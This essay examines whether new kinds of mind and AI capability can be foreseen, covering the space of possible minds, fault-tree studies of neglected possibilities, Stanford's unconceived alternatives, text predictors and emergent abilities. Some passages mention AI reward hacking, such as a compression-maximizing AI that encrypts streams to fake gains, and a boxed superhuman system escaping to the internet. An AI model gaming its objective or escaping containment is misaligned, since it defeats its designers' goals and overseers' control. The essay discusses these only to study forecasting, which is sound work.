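# Whether new kinds of mind and capability can be fully anticipated

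## What would count as a new kind of mind, and what would count as anticipating it?

People who try to anticipate artificial intelligence work from a list of possibilities. Sometimes the list is explicit, as when a team writes down the dangerous abilities it will test a model for. Often it is only the set of outcomes a forecaster has in mind. Either list may be incomplete, because a future system could have an ability, or be a kind of mind, that nobody has thought of and so nobody has tested for or assigned a probability. Whether such a list could ever be complete is partly an empirical question about how well people have foreseen past developments, and partly a question for logic and the philosophy of mind.

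Current safety testing shows the difficulty on a small scale. Evaluators test language models for strategic deception, power seeking, sycophancy, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) and similar behaviors. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, observe that these categories are useful because their meaning is known in advance. The tests therefore can't include a category that nobody could have named beforehand.

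### The space of possible minds

The full range of minds that could exist is usually called the space of possible minds, a term from the British philosopher Aaron Sloman. In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, Sloman (1984) argued against sorting the world into things with minds and things without. He wanted researchers to survey what different systems can do, then explain the differences by their underlying software-like designs. He also rejected the idea of a smooth gradient from a thermostat up to a person, because he thought the space had many discontinuities. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) lists the divisions Sloman proposed, including whether a system can model others, whether it is re-programmable, and whether it can put off a goal or must pursue it at once. A system may have one of these abilities and lack the others, so no single ranking from less mind to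 more mind captures the differences.

There is no agreed definition of what counts as a mind. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) treats being a digital mind as a matter of degree across several features. A system with stable goals, intelligence and autonomy qualifies under this approach even if it has no access to an external world. An unintelligent system also qualifies if it has a coherent personality and learns from its interactions.

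Besides animals and computers, Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, includes extraterrestrial minds and forms of biological intelligence that evolution could have produced but never did. He asks which traits have to occur together. People are aware of their surroundings, have emotions and can suffer, but he can imagine an AI that is aware of its surroundings without having emotions or being able to suffer. If human traits can occur separately like this, long experience of people is a poor guide to the combinations that might exist elsewhere.

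Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, drew a well-known map of possible minds in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*. All of humanity fits into a tiny dot on his map, because members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ very much from one another. The region around the dot contains minds that might be much smarter than ours but would still be recognisably people. Beyond it is a region for whatever those minds might grow into, and then everything else. Two AI designs on this map might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

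His argument against generalising about all possible minds rests on counting them. There are roughly two to the trillionth power specifications of a trillion bits or fewer, so a claim that all minds specifiable in that length do X has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one does has as many chances to be true. But the count doesn't give the probability of either claim, because many of those bit strings encode no mind at all, and a claim that follows from the definition of a mind, or from a theorem, holds however many cases there are. The count also doesn't show which minds people will build, and engineers may well work within a small part of that range. The argument does succeed against the common habit of predicting what a machine will do by imagining oneself in its place. Doing so considers only one possible mind and gives no grounds for extending the answer to the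 rest.

### More of the same, or something new

A large space of minds need not contain many kinds of mind. Yampolskiy proves that there are infinitely many minds by taking a mind whose favourite number is N, copying it with the favourite number N + 1, and repeating this indefinitely. He gets a second infinite family by adding a delay of one nanosecond after every computational step, then two nanoseconds, and so on. He counts each member of these families as a distinct mind, but hardly anyone would call each one a new kind of mind.

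Ivan Havel, whom Yampolskiy quotes, represents each mind as a point in a space with one axis for every ability. The point's coordinates record how much of each ability the mind has. More of a known ability moves the point further along an existing axis, while a new kind of ability requires another axis. Havel includes "unknown" abilities among his axes, but nobody can label those or say how many there are.

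The number of dimensions missing from current measures of intelligence depends on what intelligence is, and researchers disagree about that. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) contrasts a realist view, on which intelligence is a universal algorithm and systems can climb one general scale, with a pluralist view, which assesses behaviour within particular niches and contexts. A realist can expect most surprises to be about how high systems score on that scale, while a pluralist has more reason to expect abilities that the scale does not measure.

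Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes on the theory of minds, sorts new structure by its relation to the mind that acquires it in *Endo-, Dia-, Para-, and Ecto-systemic novelty* (2023). Endosystemic novelty fits in with the existing elements the way they already fit with each other, as a new word fits into a language. Diasystemic novelty consists of many shifts throughout the system that together form something coherent, as a change of grammar does. Parasystemic novelty forms its own loosely attached cluster, like scientific jargon, and ectosystemic novelty stays outside with hardly any connection, like a foreign language at first encounter. He notes that these categories overlap and that some cases are hard to place. Algebra is one of his clearer examples of diasystemic novelty. Mathematicians once wrote equations out as prose, and the move to symbols changed how they did mathematics throughout,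 whereas a new theorem would only have added to the existing results.

On this account, merely enlarging a faculty does not count as novelty. Using a bigger neural network doesn't count either, though it can make novelty possible during training. Similarly, a higher score is not itself a new kind of mind, but it may lead to one.

Benson-Tilsen's terms concern what is new to the mind that is growing. For an onlooker, whether something is new depends on the onlooker's own concepts. In an example from Pierucci and colleagues, Russian speakers must choose between *goluboy* for lighter blue and *siniy* for darker blue, where English has one word. An English speaker who lacks the two words can still see the difference and can learn the distinction in a minute, so a missing word is weak evidence of a missing concept. For the purposes of anticipation, a new kind is a mind or ability that forecasters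 cannot describe with their existing concepts. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a modest test, which is that new terminology is due when existing concepts leave an important distinction unresolved.

Much of what people call alien does not meet this definition. The word is now common in writing about AI, including *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki. Pierucci and colleagues separate several uses of it. It can describe a system that outperforms people at tasks they recognise, one that pursues goals they do not share but can state, or one that proposes scientific ideas that no research community was likely to reach but that any competent reader could follow once written down. In all these cases humans already have the concepts they need. The stronger possibility is that a language model represents and uses a distinction for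 which no adequate human concept exists. Pierucci and colleagues call this a xeno-representation and leave open whether any real model contains one.

They use the mermaid to mark the boundary. Nobody has met one, but anyone who knows what women and fish are can understand the idea. By that standard, much speculation about exotic minds recombines familiar things. A taxonomy by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, which Yampolskiy reprints, includes a super-fast human mind, a logic machine without emotion, a hive mind made of smaller minds, and a very slow mind spread over large distances. Kelly forms each one by speeding up a familiar mind, removing part of it, multiplying it or stretching it. Ball, in *The Space of Possible Minds*, argues that people will have to stop treating the human mind as the standard if they want to imagine other minds well. Sloman, in *An Alternative to Working on Machine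 Consciousness*, makes a similar plea to researchers who study only adult humans. Neither proposal guarantees that people will imagine anything more than new combinations of what they already know.

### Four grades of anticipation

"They saw it coming" can mean several things. The literature has no standard terms for the differences, so the four grades below are a working division made for this report.

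A list of hypotheses *covers* a possibility if the possibility falls under some entry, however vague. The easiest way to ensure this is to end the list with "none of the above", an entry known as the catch-all. The list is then logically exhaustive, because either one of the named hypotheses is true or none of them is. But the catch-all has little content. Yudkowsky compares having a word for "AI" to having a word for everything that isn't a duck, and the comparison fits the catch-all even better. Its members have nothing in common except their absence from the list, so hardly anything follows about what they would do or how to prepare for them. It is also hard to decide how much probability to give the catch-all.

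To *describe* a possibility is to state, before meeting it, what would set it apart. Kelly's entries do this. Pierucci and colleagues give a mathematical reason to think a mind could have features that no description captures. Descriptions in words, formulas or code are finite strings of symbols, so there are only countably many, meaning they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If we idealise the internal states of a neural network as an infinite set Z, then a property of those states is a subset of Z, made up of the states that have the property. By Cantor's theorem, an infinite set has uncountably many subsets, more than can be numbered in this way, so some properties have no finite description.

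The argument is sound, but its proponents acknowledge that its scope is limited. A physical network stores numbers to finite precision, so it has some finite number N of states. If each subset of those states counts as a property, there are 2^N properties, and a long enough catalogue could in principle specify each one. Most of these subsets are also arbitrary groupings of states that the network never uses.

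To *recognise* a possibility is to be able to pick it out when one meets it, which does not always require having described it first. Researchers could find the same structure inside a model across many prompts, alter it and measure the effects without being able to say what it represents. Similarly, biologists have found structure in sperm whales' calls, including rhythm, tempo and ornamentation, but much of what the calls communicate remains unknown. People can also meet something new without recognising that it is new. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) describes today's language models as novel enough to resist existing categories, but familiar enough that people apply those categories anyway.

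To *understand* a possibility is to know how the thing works and what it would do. Yampolskiy argues that there must be minds humans cannot fully understand, because a human mind has a finite number of possible states and other minds have far more. This follows only if understanding a thing requires a separate mental state for each of its states. Someone who grasps the rule "add one" understands infinitely many sums without a separate mental state for each. But such a compact rule may not exist for every mind, and people might not find it even if it did.

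### A list of every program

The gap between the first grade and the last is easiest to see when the list is complete. Yampolskiy assumes that all minds are programs. This is a substantive assumption, because it counts an accurate simulation of a brain as a mind, but readers who reject it can apply what follows to digital minds only. Every program is a string of zeros and ones, and each string stands for a whole number. Yampolskiy's procedure starts with an integer, checks whether it encodes a mind, keeps or discards it, and moves on to the next. The list runs from short programs to long ones because smaller numbers have shorter strings. If it starts low enough, it reaches every digital mind after a finite number of steps.

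The list achieves the first grade of anticipation perfectly, because it includes every future AI that runs on a computer, even one that would astonish everybody who met it. It also describes each AI in a sense, since the string specifies the program completely. But a person cannot tell by reading a number with ten billion digits whether the program plays chess, runs a company or repeats one step forever.

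The procedure has trouble with recognition because it depends on a check for whether a number encodes a mind. Yampolskiy points out that, by Rice's theorem, no single program can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. He proposes a time limit, which ensures that the check always finishes but makes some answers wrong, for instance when a program shows no intelligence until after the limit. The procedure doesn't provide understanding either, because a program's place on the list carries no information about what it would do. Somebody would still have to run or analyse each program, which is the work that a forecaster hoped to avoid.

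### Three senses of "impossible"

A list can also be too long, because entries that could never come true take up attention. It therefore helps to know when removing an entry is justified. People call things impossible for three different reasons.

A thing is logically impossible if it would involve a contradiction, regardless of the laws of physics or the resources available. A largest possible mind is logically impossible if a mind's size is measured by the number that encodes it, because for any candidate, a copy with a favourite number that takes more digits to write down would be larger.

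Physical impossibility is weaker than logical impossibility. Yampolskiy notes that if a mind needs a body or a machine to run on, the physical limits of computation may set a maximum size. A larger mind could still be described without contradiction and would have a number on the list of programs, but the laws of nature would not allow anything that could run it.

Whether a problem is practically impossible depends on the computing power and methods available. With unlimited computing power, a mind could solve any problem that has finitely many candidate answers by trying them all, but most real problems have too many candidates for any actual machine to check. A problem with a hundred yes-or-no choices has 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. A computer that checked a billion per second would need about forty trillion years to try them all, though a better method might solve the same problem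 in hours.

Better hardware or a better algorithm can overturn a practical verdict, and a revision of physics could overturn a physical one. A logical verdict holds only as long as its definitions do. For example, the proof about the largest mind depends on measuring size by the encoding number, so it doesn't apply to other senses of "largest". Only logical contradiction excludes a mind from the whole space of possible minds, and Yudkowsky expects that nearly any logically consistent property belongs to at least one mind in that space.

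That leaves two questions. Which kinds of mind or capability do people fail to cover, describe, recognise or understand, and could they do better? And which can they safely rule out because the description contradicts itself or a theorem?

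## Why do people reasoning about AI overlook possibilities?

When people list possibilities for AI, they miss some because nobody has the concepts to describe them. They miss others that they could have described but didn't think of. Several habits of thought cause this second kind of omission.

### What keeps a possibility off the list

People find it easiest to imagine minds with human motives. In *Missing the weird alternative*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, Yudkowsky suggests that we can easily picture a chess opponent who wants us to lose, or an AI that wants to kill us because it hates us. An AI that wants to turn everything into tiny smiling faces is much harder to think of unprompted, because nobody in our ancestors' world wanted that. People can therefore take the danger from AI seriously and still consider only what a human enemy would do.

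Using humans as the template for AI also affects guesses about its abilities. A commenter on *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people there gave too little thought to AI that does worse work than humans at a tiny fraction of the price. The commenter expects AI surveillance to involve a shallow reading of everybody's messages, rather than a single powerful mind thinking hard about what people are doing. People who picture the AI as an excellent human spy may focus on how clever it is and overlook how many messages it can read.

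A second habit is to infer future events only from past ones, which some writers call the Lucretius problem. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) cites research by Kates on people who live on flood plains. The floods they had recently lived through seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they thought worth worrying about, and Kates attributed much of this to an inability to picture floods that had never happened. An AI company would make the same mistake if it designed its safeguards around the worst thing any model had done so far. Extending trend lines has a related weakness, because a graph of scores on existing tests leaves out any ability that nobody has written a test for.

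The third habit is to search only among options one would like. Suppose designers tell a powerful AI to produce as many smiles as possible. They think of making people happy, which would produce smiles. Regular doses of heroin would produce more, and turning all matter within reach into molecule-sized smiling faces would produce more still. Yudkowsky compares the designers to somebody trying to open a stuck jar who never considers dynamite. Ignoring options they dislike saves people time when they are choosing for themselves, but it misleads them when they are predicting a machine that doesn't ignore those options.

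He says that real proposals have had this flaw. At a conference in 2009, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested programming AIs to maximise their gains in compressing sensory data, and claimed that this would motivate art and science. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI could build devices that encrypt streams of ones or zeros and then reveal the key. An encrypted stream looks random, so it hardly compresses at first. Once the key is revealed, it compresses to almost nothing, and the AI records an enormous gain without making any art or science.

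The explanation may be too broad, as Arbital concedes. If people could search only among moves they liked, no chess player could find an opponent's best reply. Yudkowsky answers that taking another agent's perspective requires a deliberate step, which people may skip when they feel warmly about the AI. His other, simpler explanation is that someone may notice that making people happy yields more smiles than doing nothing, and stop without asking whether another plan would yield more. He offers all of this as speculation about other people's psychology and reports no experiment.

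Forecasters also imagine one factor changing while the rest of the world stays the same. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* calls the resulting forecasts "incongruent". Its author overestimated how much lockdowns would make Covid figures differ between countries, without foreseeing that people who read about crowded hospitals would stay home anyway. Another example is "boxing", or keeping an AI on a sealed computer. Early discussions of AI risk devoted a whole step of the argument to whether a superhuman system could escape and reach the internet. They paid less attention to the possibility that companies would connect weaker systems to the internet for profit and keep doing so as the systems improved. Profit-seeking companies seem unlikely to keep AI locked away as it becomes steadily more useful.

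In flood control, this mistake can give the opposite of the right answer. Slovic and colleagues report that dams and levees make floods rarer, but that people who feel protected then build on the flood plain. Each flood then does so much more damage that the average yearly loss is higher than before. An engineer who assumed the number of houses would stay the same would have expected losses to fall.

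Finally, people treat what they cannot imagine as impossible. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), described this as mistaking a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity. One of his targets was John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Searle concluded that running a program can never amount to understanding. Dennett objected that readers picture a man shuffling a few slips of paper, whereas a program that could hold the conversation would be enormously complicated and need a great deal of knowledge about the world. Readers who have not imagined such a program are poorly placed to judge what it would lack.

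The objection removes one reason for thinking the program couldn't understand Chinese, but it doesn't show that the program would. Failing to picture something doesn't show that its description is contradictory. Nor does picturing something show that it is possible, since we can easily imagine a mathematician announcing the largest prime number, even though no such number exists.

### What happens to the missing probability

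A forecaster who expects to have missed some possibilities can add a catch-all category and give it some probability. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how well people do this. A fault tree is a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches. The full tree, for a car that would not start, had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh labelled "All Other Problems". Some students saw the full tree, and others saw a pruned one with three of the named branches missing. The researchers warned all the students that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility, then asked them how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

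If people had allowed for the missing branches, they would have given "other" on a pruned tree its share from the full tree plus the shares of the removed branches. Slovic and colleagues later reported that people gave it far less.

| Group that saw a pruned tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have been | What people gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
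| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Most of the probability from the removed branches went to the branches still listed. In the first student group, for example, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%. Only about a sixth of the removed branches' probability went to "other" in that group, and a little over a quarter in the second.

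The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average and certainly knew that cars have ignition systems, so ignorance cannot explain their result. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. The mechanics did slightly better than that description suggests, since they assigned about two-fifths of the missing probability to "other", but the comparison is based on 16 mechanics who saw the pruned tree and 13 who saw the full one.

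A second study repeated the finding and also found that people who saw a pruned tree judged starting failures to be less likely overall. If the same holds for AI, a shorter list of dangers makes the total danger look smaller, even if the list ends with a catch-all.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people don't fully account for causes removed from a fault tree. The availability explanation is that the removed causes don't come to mind. The ambiguity explanation is that it is unclear which branch a cause belongs to, so people may file a removed cause under a label that remains. The credibility explanation is that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. To tell these apart, they varied how believable the cover story was and separately observed people generating causes of the fault.

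To the extent that ambiguity was at work in the original experiment, people were relabelling causes rather than forgetting them. If credibility was at work, they were making a fairly sensible inference that happened to be wrong. Readers of a published list of dangerous AI abilities may make the same inference, and they will be right only if the list came from a wide search.

Applying this result to new kinds of mind takes some extrapolation. The researchers could calculate how large "other" should have been because they had removed familiar causes with known shares, and nobody can do that for AI. But if people leave too little room for ignition faults, they probably leave too little for things they have never encountered. People can also overestimate the possibilities they do list. According to Slovic and colleagues, merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem riskier regardless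 of the evidence, and leading recombinant DNA researchers soon regretted telling the public about remote dangers in their work.

### Stanford's unconceived alternatives

The people in these experiments were only filling in a questionnaire. Scientists can spend whole careers looking for rivals to a theory, so their record is a stronger test of whether effort and expertise solve the problem. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in a 2006 book that effort and expertise do not solve it.

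Kyle Stanford criticizes eliminative inference, in which an investigator rules out every rival to a hypothesis and then accepts it. The method works only if the investigator considered all the serious rivals. *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"* (Konstantinou, 2022) quotes an older version of this worry from the physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked whether we could ever dare to say that no other hypothesis is imaginable.

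*Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) summarises Stanford's main evidence, which comes from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Darwin thought that parents' features directly caused the similar features of their offspring. He did not consider that both might have a common cause in what we now call genetic material. Francis Galton overlooked the possibility that the effect of one hereditary unit depends on its relations to others. August Weismann never conceived of a process that would leave a complete copy of the hereditary information in each specialised cell. Biologists later accepted all these ideas, so Stanford argues that they were serious possibilities at the time rather than philosophical inventions.

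He infers from cases like these that present scientists are probably missing serious alternatives too. In a passage quoted in *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"* (2025), he adds that future scientists may regard some of the missing ideas as preconditions for understanding others. If so, people today could not think of all the alternatives just by trying harder, because some would make no sense until somebody had found the earlier ones.

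Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, describes the argument as combining two familiar ones. The first is underdetermination, the point that the same data may fit several theories. The second has the form of the pessimistic induction, which says that past successful theories turned out false, so ours probably will too. Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, thinks his version is harder to dismiss because it generalises from scientists rather than theories. Today's theories may be far better than Darwin's, but it is less plausible that today's scientists are more imaginative than he was.

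Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith objected in 2008 that this argument generalizes too quickly from individual scientists to science as a whole. Other people later found what Darwin had missed. Science now has many more people, and they communicate better, so the community may find alternatives that individual members miss.

Stanford accepts that science has grown and is better organised, but argues that it has also become more conservative. Gentlemen of independent means could once study whatever they liked, but professional scientists depend on their colleagues' opinion, and since the Second World War most academic researchers have had to persuade a panel of peers before starting a project. He cites an experiment in which reviewers rated invented studies of conventional treatments above studies of unorthodox ones with equally strong evidence. He also points out that young researchers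 now find it harder to get funding. Those under 40 won over half of the competitive research awards from the US National Institutes of Health in 1980, but fewer than 17% in 2003. In models of idealised scientific communities, sharing information more freely leads scientists to agree sooner, but also makes them more likely to settle on a mistaken view.

This is good evidence that unorthodox ideas have trouble getting funded, but weaker evidence that nobody conceives them, because a scientist may think of an alternative, propose it and be turned down. Stanford admits that it is hard to weigh these changes against the advantages of size. His conclusion that modern science is more vulnerable than before relies heavily on complaints from scientists and administrators, who are well placed to notice cautious grant proposals but cannot count theories that nobody has thought of.

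Ruhmkorff objects to the induction itself. Stanford's examples are all theories that scientists later discarded, and a discarded theory is usually replaced by something new. So the examples would look the same whether serious alternatives were plentiful or scarce. If each field had only a few, past failures would even be encouraging, because each one would leave fewer wrong theories to try. Ruhmkorff grants that individual scientists are bad at noticing alternatives that exist, but he rejects the inference that there are probably always alternatives to notice. He compares it to concluding that there are probably always tigers nearby because people are bad at spotting them.

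One might also object that the induction proves too much, since somebody overlooked something at the start of nearly every successful inquiry. Stanford limits this problem by applying the induction only where scientists reason by elimination and there is good reason to doubt that they can exhaust the alternatives. Defenders of science also reply that parts of old theories survive in new ones, so parts of ours probably will too. Stanford answers that this helps only if we can say in advance which parts will survive. In *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023) argue that the strength and reach of his induction vary from case to case. That seems right, so AI needs its own examination.

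### Does the argument carry over to AI?

Stanford's argument applies most directly to safety testing. If a company tests a model for every danger on its list, finds none and concludes that the model is safe, it has made an eliminative inference. That conclusion is reliable only if the list is complete, and the history Stanford describes is a reason to doubt that expertise alone can make it so.

This argument fits long-range forecasting less well. The ideas that Darwin missed were compatible with the evidence he had, whereas a future ability may depend on an invention that nobody has made yet, so failing to list it need not be a mistake. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* similarly suggests that it would have been a lot to ask for anyone to single out something like today's language models before GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI. On the other hand, AI forecasts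 escape one of Ruhmkorff's complaints, because researchers can count both successful and failed predictions. It remains unclear whether AI has many serious alternatives or few, since the number of possible programs doesn't show which ones people will build.

The comments on the LessWrong post provide a test case for the community objection. The post claimed that no one, to its author's knowledge, had drawn attention to a future in which companies gradually release AI systems for profit and boxing becomes largely irrelevant. The researcher Kaj Sotala replied that he had always had something like this among his default scenarios. He and Yampolskiy had written in 2015 about the financial incentive to keep deploying more capable systems, and he had returned to the subject in 2018. Another reader complained that the discussion was hidden in chapter 22 of a book he had bought and partly read. Godfrey-Smith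 is right, then, that a community can have an idea that some of its members lack, but those members will still leave it out of their reasoning until they learn of it.

### Overlooked, or considered and judged unlikely?

The same exchange shows how easily "nobody thought of it" can be false. The post counts people as having highlighted a scenario only if they described it in enough detail to single it out *and* gave it a non-trivial probability. That standard doesn't distinguish unawareness, where someone never had the scenario in mind, from the case where someone described it and put its chance at one in ten thousand. The unaware person needs only to hear about the scenario, while the other needs evidence or a better argument.

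The best evidence of whether someone overlooked a possibility is a document written before the event. An explicit estimate, or a reason for dismissing the scenario, proves that the writer had considered it. Silence proves much less, unless the writer was trying to be complete. A manual on why cars fail to start is incomplete if it never mentions the ignition, but an essay on batteries is not. What people say afterwards is even weaker evidence, because an outcome seems more foreseeable once it has happened. The LessWrong author concedes that his whole diagnosis may be hindsight bias.

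One way to test whether people have overlooked a possibility is to mention it to them without offering new evidence. Those who had already weighed it have little reason to change their estimate, while those who had missed it should change theirs, perhaps by a lot. Arbital makes the same prediction, then reports that people often resist when a critic points out a weird alternative. Yudkowsky attributes this to an instinct for defending a plan they find convenient. But people who had considered the alternative and found it implausible would probably resist too, so one should ask people who resist for their reasons.

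If people change their estimates a lot after hearing about a possibility, that doesn't prove they had overlooked it, because discussing a hazard can make it seem likelier without adding any evidence. A fairer test would also mention a possibility the same people were known to have considered, and check whether the one they seemed to have overlooked changed their estimates more.

Forecasters who use a catch-all category are harder to classify. Someone who gave 20% to "something else" included the surprising outcome in their forecast without thinking of it, so it is more useful to ask whether they also described that outcome.

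## Which developments in AI were foreseen, and which were not?

A forecaster can describe a development correctly and still get its date or size wrong. In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would imitate people in typed conversation so well that an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Programs did this convincingly only in the 2020s, about two decades later than he predicted, but he had described the ability. People are less prepared when forecasters are wrong about the kind of development, because what arrives matches no description they had.

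A prediction should count only if it was specific enough to single out the development, because with hindsight people can find hints of one in almost any old text. For each case, the questions are whether anyone described the new kind of mind or capability before it appeared, who did, and whether other people took them seriously.

### The text predictor

The language models behind today's chatbots began as text predictors. In training, an algorithm adjusts a network to give a high probability to each next token (a word or part of a word) in enormous amounts of writing. To produce text, a program picks a token from the network's predictions, adds it to the text so far and runs the network again. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and especially GPT-3 (2020) could translate, summarise, answer questions and write in many different voices, depending on the text they had to continue, although nobody had trained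 them separately for each task.

Writers on advanced AI had mostly prepared for other kinds of system. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible systems into oracles that answer questions, genies that carry out commands, sovereigns that pursue goals on their own, and tools. Yudkowsky's arguments were mainly about systems whose behaviour follows from a goal. This focus was reasonable because many researchers in the 2010s expected general intelligence to come from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results and so tends to produce agents.

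GPT-3 fits none of Bostrom's four types well. An oracle is supposed to give true answers, but GPT-3 predicts likely text, so it will continue a conspiracy theorist's blog post with more conspiracy theory. It can act as a genie for a while if the preceding text reads like a conversation with one. In a story with a hero and a villain, the same network writes both characters' plans, so no single goal can be attributed to it. Soon after GPT-3's release, the philosopher David Chalmers compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents.

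Some people had come much closer, though mostly outside the literature on AI risk. In 1999 the computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposed text compression as a test for artificial intelligence. Suppose a model knows how probable every possible stretch of human conversation is. Given a question Q, it can work out the probability that a person would give the answer A:

P(A | Q) = P(Q followed by A) / P(Q)

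If the model picks its answers with these probabilities, its replies will follow the same pattern as a person's, and a questioner won't be able to tell them apart. So a good enough text predictor would pass Turing's test. Better predictions also give smaller compressed files, because a compressor can store a symbol of probability p in about log₂(1/p) bits. In 2006 the AI researcher Marcus Hutter began offering prize money for compressing a 100-megabyte extract of Wikipedia, on the theory that doing it well requires intelligence.

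Mahoney had the central idea twenty years before GPT-2, but he did not describe a product that people would direct with written instructions and use for thousands of jobs. The people who took him seriously were mainly interested in compression, and the limits on running time and memory in Hutter's contest excluded the huge networks that eventually succeeded.

Researchers who built language models saw other signs of what was coming. In 2011 Ilya Sutskever, James Martens and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network that wrote text one character at a time, and suggested that a far larger one might do better by brute force alone. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found that a single unit inside it had learned to track whether the reviewer liked the product. But *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, a 2016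 paper from Google, valued better prediction largely because it helps with tasks such as speech recognition and translation.

In January 2019, a month before GPT-2, Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, published a book-length report arguing that advanced AI could be a collection of services, each doing a bounded task, rather than a single agent with goals. One of those services could be developing new ones. Four years later, he thought this general model fitted the facts quite well, but he admitted that language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single model could translate, summarise, program and answer medical questions. He was closer in predicting that systems would learn from large collections of text to predict what people approve of.

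Some of Drexler's critics give him less credit. One admirer pointed out that he had foreseen millions of AIs instead of one huge system. A critic replied that there were only a handful of different models, and that the millions were copies of GPT-4, which nobody had ever disputed would happen. Both can cite the same facts because "many AIs" can mean many copies or many different models. Drexler's report covered language models, since they provide services, and it described part of how people would use them, but it did not describe the technology.

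The fullest description of GPT came after it was built. In the September 2022 essay "Simulators", a writer using the name Janus argued that existing categories of AI did not fit GPT. Janus distinguished the trained network from the characters in its text, as one distinguishes the laws of physics from the things that obey them. Those laws do not ensure that any particular animal survives, and the network can likewise produce a character who pleads for its life and then end the scene.

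Janus's essay recalls enjoying the crude text generators of 2015 without ever asking what would happen if they kept getting better at prediction. Janus called this a "huge mistake" that it took GPT-3 to correct, and knew of no explicit discussion from before GPT of where such improvement would lead in the limit. Mahoney's argument is such a discussion, or very nearly one.

A description written afterwards can still be misleading. Yudkowsky objected to the idea that a text predictor can be no cleverer than the people it imitates. The internet probably contains lists that give the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. Whoever made such a list only had to multiply the primes, but a model that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the rest, which is much harder. Janus had not claimed that predictors stop at human level, but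 the word "simulator" does suggest copying. Readers disagreed about whether the essay's main claim was mistaken, obvious or a real advance.

On this evidence, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, the best-known writers on AI risk, did not foresee the text predictor as a kind of AI system, though they could have. The necessary concepts were available by 1999, and someone only had to combine Mahoney's argument with the expectation of much larger networks. Companies have since trained their text predictors to keep to one assistant character and to complete long tasks, partly by reinforcement learning, so the goal-directed agents that Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote about are now a more natural comparison than they were in 2020.

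### Emergent abilities

Researchers could study smaller text predictors to learn what larger ones would do, but in 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues argued that this sometimes fails. They called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of their examples, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers, and performance jumped at the version with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

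Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. If the test gives credit only when all ten are right, the expected score is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
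| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

The models improve steadily, from five mistakes per answer to two and then to one in every two answers. Anyone who looks only at the last column sees almost no success, then a little, then a sudden jump. A small test makes the jump look even more sudden. With a hundred questions, the weakest model has about a 91% chance of getting none right, so a researcher may conclude that it lacks an ability it shows only rarely.

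Schaeffer and his co-authors checked this against real models. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement looked smooth. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, appeared under just two scoring methods, one that requires an exact match and one that requires the right choice from a list. The researchers also made ordinary image-processing networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by grading them all-or-nothing.

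This is strong evidence against reading a sharp curve as a sudden change inside the model, but it doesn't make the all-or-nothing score wrong. A password with one wrong character doesn't work, and a program with one serious error may not run. People who use a model for such tasks do see it go from useless to useful over a fairly short range of sizes. They can use the smooth measure to anticipate the change only if somebody has chosen that measure beforehand and can forecast how it will rise.

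Later research found that predicting these jumps is harder than the ten-token example suggests. In late 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues published a method that gives small models extra training on the task itself, which makes the jump appear at smaller sizes. By tracking how the jump shifted with the amount of extra training, they could in some cases predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. This is useful, but companies increase computing power by much larger factors over a few years.

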